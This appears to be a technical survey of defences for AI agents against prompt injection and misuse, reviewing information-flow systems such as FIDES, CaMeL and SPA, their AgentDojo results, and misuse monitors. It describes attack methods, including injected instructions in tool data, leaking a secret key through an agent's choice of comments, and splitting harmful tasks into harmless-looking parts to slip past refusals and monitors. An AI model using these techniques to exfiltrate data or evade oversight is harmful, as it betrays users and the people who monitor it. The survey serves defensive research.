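These guarantees apply whatever the model decides, but each depends on something else being right:

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Every tool call satisfies the policy for its labels | Labels and policies are correct, and the user's request, developer's instructions and tool descriptions are trustworthy |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add tool calls to the program, and every call satisfies the policies | The user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter is correct, and policies cover the data flows that matter |
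| multi-CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add calls to any agent's program | As for CaMeL, with agents arranged in a tree and every message between them going through the interpreter |
| Context minimization | Deleted text can't directly influence later model calls | Code removes every copy that the model could read, and restricts what the text could influence earlier |

Under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still decide which branch of an existing program runs. If a program closes an issue when the quarantined model labels it a duplicate, an attacker may be able to get the issue closed. Both systems guarantee only that the attacker can't make the agent do something the program has no branch for.

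Costa and colleagues also prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting states d₁ and d₂:

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data

The calls therefore can't copy a secret into a public place, because the public result would then change with the secret. The property doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which calls the agent chooses to make. If an agent posted a thank-you comment only when `.env` contained a certain key, the comment would reveal that the key was there without copying it.

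A stronger property, noninterference, covers these choices too. Costa and colleagues chose not to adopt it because it would in effect ban public writing after a call to any tool that might read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic, always giving the same reply to the same input. The proof applies to the algorithm in the paper and doesn't show that Microsoft's released code implements it correctly.

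Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it. A computer checked the proof. They say CaMeL has no comparable proof. Their proof allows for models that reply at random, but it doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. A program can also deliberately relax the rule about untrusted data.

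Tracking data more thoroughly can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL running GPT-5.2 with normal tracking. None succeeded with strict tracking, which also follows how data affects a program's choices.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. It also has about 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark places instructions for these goals in the data the agent's tools return. It measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds.

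Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They compared it with a basic agent that reads every tool result and a version that hides all results and never opens them. The percentages show the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs. The fifth column averages the settings with equal weight. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly and cases that their policies permitted.

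| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% | 0 |
| Everything hidden, with checks | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 46% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% | 0 |

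Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with the same kind of checks. However, it completed 34 points fewer than the undefended agent and only 4 points more than the agent that never opened hidden results, though Costa and colleagues found that some of that last agent's successes were lucky guesses or tasks that required no action.

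Switching to o1, a better OpenAI reasoning model from the same period, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68% and widened its lead over the basic agent with checks to 16 points. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions from an untrusted file, which the policy forbids.

The zero in the last column shows that the checks worked when the labels were right, but not how well developers would choose labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they chose labels knowing where the attacks would be. A developer of a real product has to choose labels without knowing this.

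AgentDojo's scoring is another reason to treat small numbers with care. In one case from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which tests another enforcement system, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had added a recommendation for a different hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted the reviews. AgentDojo can also count an attack as successful when the policy blocked its tool calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore adds a second measure that excludes attacks in which the policy blocked every identifiable harmful call.

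### CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was another case of an agent quoting hotel reviews. In the other, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had changed.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, an open-weight model from Xiaomi. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack, and planned 432 attacked runs for each configuration. Some attacked runs didn't finish, and the attack figures exclude them.

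| CaMeL configuration | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| Policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| Policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Because there were only 16 different tasks, these completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Garby and colleagues didn't test an undefended agent with either model, so the table doesn't show how much protection the fixed program provided.

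By their analysis, the attack in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. Fixing the program in advance should generally stop these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the program could already contain the calls the attacker needed, so stopping the attack depended on policies. A high overall score on AgentDojo therefore partly reflects how many of its attacks are in the first group, which is easier to stop.

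Peters-Gill and colleagues provide an undefended baseline. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Their agents used no data policies, so the results reflect only the protection that fixed programs and separate message channels provide.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
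| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is designed to prevent. The benchmark's attacks already fail against GPT-5.5, so they can no longer show whether either defence helps that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it.

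*AutoDojo* (2026) includes such adaptive attacks. It tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models in three of AgentDojo's settings. Most combinations of model and defence let fewer than 3% of the attacks through.

Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so most of the loss came from planning ahead rather than from separating the messages.

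Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori, which they built in LLMbda. Running on GPT-5.2 with its rules on, Randori completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. This was partly because its planner can declare in advance that a task requires acting on certain untrusted data. To pay a bill, for example, the agent has to use the amount and account number on the bill.

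Two attacks succeeded against Randori in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly marked the file as untrusted, but the planner had allowed its use because the user had asked for it. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to make such exceptions, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer complete the task when the file had not been tampered with.

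## What do enforced flow rules cost, and what do they miss?

Enforced flow rules stop an agent from doing some useful work. Labels build up as a workflow runs, so the rules start to block harmless calls along with dangerous ones, or send them to a person for approval. The rules can also miss a flow, for example when a label is lost between sessions or someone labelled the data wrongly. Several proposals let the agent do more useful work, but many of them rely on a model to judge when a label can be removed.

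### Label creep in a team of agents

How far label creep spreads in a team of agents depends on which agents pass data to which others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this in a simulation that used no language models. Each task was a random set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. Most experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, divided at random among the agents.

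The simulation marks some calls as sensitive. An agent's label rises to "high" when it makes a sensitive call, or when it receives or forwards data with a high label, and it never comes down again. Gregory and colleagues then count the calls that the label touches:

loss = (calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all calls)

Some loss is unavoidable because the sensitive calls themselves count. The researchers therefore also report the excess loss. This is the loss in a given layout minus the loss in an ideal one, where each agent has a direct link to every agent it exchanges data with and no other links. These are the results for five agents when four of the 20 calls are sensitive:

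| Layout | How data travels | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Directly between any two agents | About none |
| Ring | Through neighbours | About 3 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | Through two managers and a supervisor | About 4 points |
| Star | Through one orchestrator | About 5 points |

Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between loss and density, the share of possible links that exist, was −0.96. A correlation of −1 would mean that a denser layout always had a lower loss. Denser layouts let more data travel directly, without passing through other agents and raising their labels.

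Direct links also have a drawback, because someone has to monitor them. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network, with 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But that average includes networks too sparse to connect all the agents. The connected example they tested had seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

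A developer can also group the sensitive tools in a few agents, for example by giving all the banking tools to one agent. With ten sensitive calls, grouping lowered the total loss in every layout. But the excess loss rose in layouts without direct links, because grouping helped the ideal layout more. Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, since each agent's context is a separate compartment.

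### One secret and four agents

A small example shows how a coordinator adds to the loss. Suppose four agents make one call each:

1. Agent A reads a private customer record.
2. Agent B uses the record to check the customer's settings.
3. Agent C reads a public bug report.
4. Agent D uses the bug report to post a public reply.

If A sends its result directly to B, and C sends its result directly to D, only calls 1 and 2 carry the high label. The loss is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

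Now suppose all data goes through one coordinator, which forwards the customer record to B first. This raises the coordinator's label to high. When it later forwards the bug report to D, the report arrives with a high label, and the rules restrict the public reply even though nothing secret went into it. The rules don't restrict call 3, because C makes it before receiving anything from the coordinator. The loss is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

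The loss depends on the order of the calls. If D gets the bug report before B gets the customer record, the loss returns to 50%. The four calls can run in six orders, and call 2 comes before call 4 in three of them. A developer could therefore avoid some label creep by scheduling the public work first, without changing the policy.

Many products use this layout, including Deep Agents and Anthropic's research system. The simulation underestimates the loss in such designs in one respect, because it lets the coordinator start an agent's work without passing on any labelled context. In a real supervisor, a model writes the instruction, and under a conservative rule that instruction carries the label of everything the model has read. Agent C's call would then be restricted too, raising the loss to 100%.

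This conflicts with reliability, because Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator catches mistakes that independent agents let through. A developer can ease the conflict by keeping the data out of the coordinator's context, as FIDES does with hidden variables and multi-CaMeL does with separate message channels.

The percentages don't transfer to real products. The simulation uses random graphs, which real tasks don't resemble, and it counts as lost many calls in a high-label context that a real policy would permit, such as reading another file. It also has only two labels and no way to relax them. The ranking of layouts is more credible than the sizes of the gaps between them, because the ranking follows from how labels combine. Even the ideal layout lost some calls, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a better layout can't remove the need to relax labels.

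### Influence without copying

In the attack on the triage agent, the stranger's issue leads the agent to post the contents of `.env`. The comment contains passwords but may contain none of the stranger's words. A tracker that follows copied text would connect the comment to `.env` but not to the issue that caused it. When data changes what a program does without appearing in the result, security researchers call it an implicit flow.

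FIDES (Costa et al.) covers the integrity side of this, because its planner applies the context label to the decision to make a call as well as to the call's arguments. But FIDES can't detect whether the issue influenced a particular call, so it treats every later call as influenced.

The formal guarantee is weaker for secrets, because explicit secrecy doesn't cover what the agent's choice of calls reveals. Garby and colleagues warn that such leaks can be made efficient. For example, if an agent chose each comment from 256 harmless ones according to the next 8 bits of a secret key, 16 comments would reveal a 128-bit key without copying any of it.

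In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to determine whether outside text actually influenced an agent's calls. Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a finished run and traces each consequential call back to the outside text that could have reached it. It first looks for that text in the call's arguments by comparing wording and meaning. If it finds no match, it gives a model two versions of the agent's history, one with the outside text replaced by a neutral placeholder. The model then judges whether the agent would have made the same call without that text.

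Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen. Half the scenarios contain a real flow from an outside source to a consequential call. The F1 score combines the share of flows found with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Real flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
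| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

In the 40 scenarios that depend on influence without copying, NeuroTaint found 37 flows and the baseline found 17.

Cai and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. On two older benchmarks, where the task is to judge whether an action was unsafe, the two tools scored almost the same. The baseline also raised no alarms in four frameworks, including Google's ADK, which suggests that it didn't fit those frameworks' tools. This doesn't explain the gap, because the baseline's F1 rises only to about 0.58 when those four frameworks are excluded.

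A bigger difficulty is that the baseline looks for known paths between tools, whereas FIDES as published labels the agent's decisions, so the baseline's misses don't establish that FIDES would let the same calls through. The 106 false alarms are more informative about FIDES, because FIDES also assumes influence wherever influence is possible. In a system that blocks calls, each of those alarms could stop the agent from doing something harmless for the user. Wang and colleagues list both NeuroTaint and FIDES as unrefereed preprints and advise readers to discount conclusions in this area more heavily.

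NeuroTaint also works only after the fact. It can show an investigator which web page led to an email, or help a developer find a missing rule, but it can't stop the agent from sending the email.

### Labels that outlast a session

Labels can also disappear when a session ends. In another of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory. A few days later, it retrieves the note and puts the figures in a report. If the framework saved the text without its label, it treats the forecast as ordinary data in the second session.

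*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) proposes a design that keeps the labels. In its example, an agent fetches an invoice on Monday after an attacker has changed the account number on it. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent would send the money to the attacker by doing what the user asked, so the attacker needs no hidden instruction.

SPA stores the invoice with its label. On Tuesday, a planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, as in CaMeL. The planner receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. Code then checks the whole plan against the flow rules. The stored label marks the account number as untrusted, so if a rule requires trusted payment details, the code rejects the plan before any money moves.

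The same check covers untrusted data that influences an action without being copied into it. If a plan posts a comment only when an issue mentions a crash, the comment gets the condition's untrusted label, even if its wording is fixed. SPA can do this because the condition is written in the plan, whereas an agent that chooses each step as it goes makes such decisions inside the model.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, then again after splitting each task into two to five linked requests. They ran 949 attacked trials per configuration with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

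| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, flow rules off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, flow rules on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests, flow rules off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests, flow rules on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the flow rules stopped the four remaining successful attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. They rejected about 53% of all runs, usually because the plan passed text from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input. On linked requests, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful with the rules on, but these were probably scoring errors because SPA had rejected the plans.

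The attacks were weak, so the rules may be more worthwhile than these results suggest. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their fixed injection text rarely tested the delayed route through memory. Even with the flow rules off and the planner able to read the stored contents, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of the rules much better than their benefit. Girrens and Wang consider those drawbacks inherent to strict integrity rules.

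### Labels that are wrong from the start

Every check depends on labels that a developer chose. SPA treats its labels and tool policies as trusted, so a mistake in them can cause it to accept a dangerous plan or reject a safe one. Girrens and Wang leave measuring how well such systems tolerate mistakes to future work.

The labeling in Microsoft's triage example is probably too strict. The sample code applies a private label to every file that `read_file` returns, so in a public repository the agent would need approval to quote code that anyone can already read. Labeling files by path would fix this, with `.env` private and the source-code folder public.

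The opposite mistake, trusting hostile text, is harder to notice because nothing gets blocked. Microsoft labels the same files as trusted, so if someone copied a hostile bug report into the folder as test data, it would count as trusted too, as it would in a private GitHub repository.

Missing labels are a separate problem, especially when a company adds tools faster than it can review them. *APPA* (2026) proposes tracking unlabelled tools as unresolved sources instead of guessing their labels. A call can go ahead only if it satisfies the policy despite the missing labels, and the paper claims that any check that passes this way would also pass with the labels filled in. This avoids the risk of a permissive default, but unlabelled tools may then delay more of the work.

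### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve blocked calls recovers lost work, but when requests are frequent, people stop reading them and approve them out of habit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this confirmation fatigue. An attacker then only needs to get a bad request in among the good ones.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that flow rules can reduce this problem. Many products already ask the user before every consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but requests approval for others. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call would break the policy. The usual comparison hides this benefit because it compares a guarded agent that can't ask for help with an unguarded agent that, in practice, would ask all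 the time.

They counted the approvals each kind of agent would need on AgentDojo. They also built their own agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Prudentia's model is told the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. These are the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025:

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
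| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with flow rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. It needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7%).

No people took part in this experiment. Kolluri and colleagues counted the policy violations in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve each one and would stop any harmful call. The results are good evidence that labels reduce the number of approval requests, but they can't show whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

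How much the rules hinder an agent also depends on whether it has to act on what it reads. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use web browsers, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The only ordinary tasks in that test were posting a comment and upvoting a post. An agent can do both without reading what strangers wrote, but the triage agent has to read it to do its job.

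When a task depends on outside text, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the text, which means marking it as trusted. If an email lists ten to-do items that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

Endorsement saves effort but makes a careless decision more dangerous. If a maintainer endorses a bug report without noticing the hidden instruction at the bottom, the triage agent's context stays trusted and the attacker can use `write_file` through it. With ten separate approvals, the maintainer would at least have seen the edit before it happened. Endorsement is therefore best for short texts that a person can read in full. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it show where the data came from and how it is labelled.

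### Who may relax a label?

Endorsement raises the trust in a piece of data, and declassification is the counterpart for secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information. For example, a support agent may have to tell a customer one fact from a private file, and without declassification the file's label would block the reply.

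It is hard to write a general rule for declassification, which means lifting restrictions on where data can go, because whether a disclosure is safe depends on the situation. A customer's address is fine in a message to the courier but harmful in a public comment. For this reason, Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia and ask the user to approve each disclosure.

*Agent libOS* (2026) takes a similarly narrow approach. Older research on declassification deals with what a program may release, who may release it, where and when. In this system, each release allows one sender to send one exact message to one destination, once. If a maintainer lets the triage agent quote a line from a private log under issue 214, the agent can't use that permission for another line or another issue. The system can't control what the recipient does with the message.

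A narrow release still needs authorisation, and several designs leave that to a model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" only if the output has nothing to do with the records. This would let the triage agent post a thank-you comment after reading a private file. Because this checker never sees the rest of the conversation, an attacker has fewer ways to manipulate it. But the attacker may still influence the proposed output, and the checker could miss a secret that the agent has encoded or only hinted at. A limit that relies on this checker is therefore no longer independent of a model's decisions.

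*Agent libOS* lets a classifier veto a release or pass it to a person, but not approve one by itself. Similarly, *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for teams of agents, lets a model point to the passages that bear on a release, but the model's explanation isn't enough to authorise the release. Limiting models in this way keeps the guarantee intact if a model is fooled, but recovers less of the blocked work.

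### Keeping only the labels that matter

Another response is to limit how far labels spread. A model may have 30 messages in its context and use only two of them. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the reply only the labels of the inputs that influenced it, an approach researchers call permissive propagation.

Costa and colleagues describe a procedure in which an analysis identifies the messages that influenced the reply, and the model then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The second step makes the new label defensible because the model can't copy from a private file it didn't receive, even if the analysis left the file out by mistake. Such a mistake may make the new reply worse. The choice of which messages to keep may still depend on the private file, so a small implicit flow can remain.

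In an agent setting, Siddiqui and colleagues' method produced a less restrictive label than a baseline that asks the model to predict the label in more than 85% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how many more tasks an agent could finish. The method also needs extra computation for each reply. Costa and colleagues say FIDES could accommodate the method, but they left it out for simplicity.

Labels can also apply to parts of a message. GitHub assigns an issue's number, while a stranger writes its title and body, so a developer could label the number trusted and the rest untrusted. Girrens and Wang suggest labels for individual fields and rules for individual arguments. A payment tool could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted note to the recipient. These changes don't rely on a model's judgement, but they help only where data arrives in separate fields. They can't separate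 a real bug from a hostile instruction when a stranger mixes both in one paragraph.

*GIF* (2026) labels each token in the context and estimates how strongly it influenced the tokens that the model wrote. Influence alone isn't enough to decide whether to block a call, because untrusted text may be the data that the user asked about. *GIF* therefore passes the estimates to another model, which answers "Allow" or "Deny", so the decision again depends on a model's judgement.

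*Sightline* (2026) measures the trade-off more directly. It estimates which inputs flow into each tool call and drops the labels of the others. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, it removed 50.0% of the label creep, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels on almost all the attack text, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

Halving the unnecessary restrictions is useful, particularly for an agent that would otherwise ask for approval many times a day. But if the tracker drops a label by mistake, the policy has nothing to check. The 3.9% also comes from a fixed set of episodes, and a persistent attacker may succeed more often.

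## Can narrow scope hide a harmful purpose?

Flow rules restrict where data may go, but a task can satisfy all of them and still be harmful. To prevent harmful tasks, developers rely partly on the model, because companies train models to refuse requests that would help someone commit a crime or hurt people. A model can base a refusal only on the text it receives. This leads to an argument against narrow scope:

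1. Whether a model refuses depends on what it can infer about the purpose of a request.
2. A workflow can divide a harmful task so that each model receives a part that looks harmless.
3. Scoping that protects data can therefore also remove the evidence a model needs in order to refuse.

Experiments support this for most of the models tested. But some harmful tasks are hard to divide into separate steps, and the danger is smaller if another component sees the whole task and can stop it.

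### Does refusal depend on seeing the purpose?

Isak and Dressman (2026) test this most directly in *Magnet*. They gave nine models the same subtasks in three ways: all in one prompt, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a separate session with a fresh context window. They used two harmful objectives and counted a run as successful if it produced about half of what the objective required. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% in separate sessions. Among the runs that failed, refusals also became less common as the models were given less context.

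The rise from 26% to 37.4% is the most relevant to agent workflows, because an isolated subagent also starts without the earlier conversation. But dividing the task made no meaningful difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the test covered only two objectives, so we can't tell whether this would hold for others.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks involving databases, code repositories and messaging systems. Each agent received every task whole and then in parts, with the conversation cleared between parts.

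| | Whole task | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Tasks refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Tasks fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so better safety training hasn't removed the problem. Some of the effect may come from wording, because the parts describe the work differently from the original request. Isak and Dressman's comparison isolates scope better. The Qwen agent also accepted most of the whole tasks, so a clear view of the purpose isn't enough to make an agent refuse.

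### Do harmful tasks always divide into harmless parts?

Kothamasu and colleagues warn that tasks from older benchmarks may not split into harmless-looking parts, because a single part can still reveal the harmful intent. They therefore designed their own tasks to be divisible, and three safety classifiers judged about 97% of the resulting parts harmless. Their results show what happens when a harmful task can be split this way, but not how often that is possible.

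*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from 50 difficult biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models refuse them. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when they were asked whole. When they were split into fragments, it answered 48.3% of the fragments, so about half still failed.

Dividing a task also has drawbacks for the attacker. When Brown and colleagues divided harmless questions that a model would answer anyway, accuracy fell. When agents didn't finish a divided task in tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, the cause was usually an ordinary mistake in using the tools rather than a refusal.

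Some parts of a task are harmful in any context, such as a threat against a named person, however little the model knows about the sender. But an attacker can give those parts to a different model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that a capable, well-guarded model could do the difficult but harmless work while a weaker model without safeguards did the easy but harmful work. They concluded that testing models one at a time is inadequate. Even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse without producing anything malicious, and its decision to help would be correct given the text it received.

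### Who sees the whole task?

The workers can have narrow scope if something else sees the whole task and can stop it. In Deep Agents, for example, the main agent reads the user's request before delegating anything to isolated subagents, so it can refuse then. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to monitors, which are separate systems that read an agent's record and flag harmful behaviour. An orchestrator's record contains every subtask it sends out, which makes it "the natural place to watch". A monitor that reads only one subagent's record may find nothing wrong.

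This reply fails if the orchestrator doesn't refuse. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker model on a set of hard cybersecurity exercises. The model solved none of them with a standard agent setup, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% when it supervised stronger agents that never received the full task. A monitor that read one context at a time caught about 20% of these attacks, but nearly all attacks whose parts were in a single conversation. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attackers used this approach against thirty victims in the GTG-1002 campaign, giving Claude Code small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

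A LangGraph workflow can have the same gap without an orchestrating model. If ordinary code calls a model at each node and builds each prompt from a few state keys, the developer knows the workflow's purpose, but none of the prompts reveal it. Someone who doesn't share the developer's aims, such as the developer's employer or the model provider, then has to check that purpose.

### How well do checks over the whole sequence work?

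Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial transcripts. Some show a user dividing a harmful task into parts, and others show a prompt injection. The monitors give each message they judge a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The table gives results for four designs that use Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs. A flag is "on time" if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harmful goal is complete.

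| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks flagged | Flagged on time | Injections flagged | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The overall intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable setting | – |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations that another model call selects from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

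A wider view raises detection on divided tasks from 78% to about 95%. The low figures for timing overstate the problem, because almost all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues inspected a sample of 21 and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive email, and only one had no basis. A security team might welcome many of those warnings, but an automatic block at that stage would also stop people whose preparation was innocent.

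False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If a company ran 10,000 tasks a day and ten were harmful, the monitor in the third row, at these settings, would catch about nine of them and raise up to 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. Pramod and colleagues often could not meet a stricter 2% limit on false alarms.

That count leaves out flags on conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The agent was about to stop anyway, so these flags use up reviewers' time without preventing anything.

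The transcripts are also easier to monitor than real traffic in one respect, because one model wrote them all and no attacker was adapting to the monitor. The detection rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on real traffic.

The cost depends on how often the monitor reads the conversation again. If a run has N messages of L tokens each and the monitor reads everything so far after every message, it reads:

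L × (1 + 2 + … + N) = L × N(N + 1)/2

For 70 messages of 200 tokens, a monitor that rereads all earlier messages whenever a new one arrives processes 497,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 for one that reads each message once. A developer can reduce this by running the check only before consequential tool calls. In these tests, asking the monitor to reason at length before scoring used many more tokens for little or no benefit. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6, it multiplied the output tokens by 38 to 113 and made detection of divided tasks slightly worse. With Gemma 4, it multiplied them by 49 to 80 for a small improvement.

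### Checks across sessions and accounts

An attacker can also spread the parts of a task over several sessions, so no single conversation contains all of it. Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious past requests. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the user's history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker could still cause considerably more false alarms by adding many harmless requests.

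If the attacker uses several accounts, one user's history isn't enough either. The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues groups similar requests from different accounts and sends only the most suspicious groups to a model for closer reading. In simulated traffic, it caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added negligible delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

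Isak and Dressman propose tracking what a user has obtained, since anyone can give an innocent reason for a request. Their system marks each session with a 1 for every listed component it produced and a 0 for the rest, then combines the sessions with a logical OR. If a harmful objective needs four components, three sessions might combine like this:

(1,0,0,0) OR (0,0,1,0) OR (1,0,0,0) = (1,0,1,0)

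The user now has two of the four components. The repeated session doesn't add to that count and harmless sessions can't lower it, so padding with either doesn't hide the pattern. But the system recognises only objectives that experts have listed, and it assumes that the attacker keeps one account.

### What a wide view exposes

A reviewer that reads the whole sequence also reads the data that the developer separated. If one step handles medical records and another handles payments, the reviewer may receive both, and its logs become another place they can leak from.

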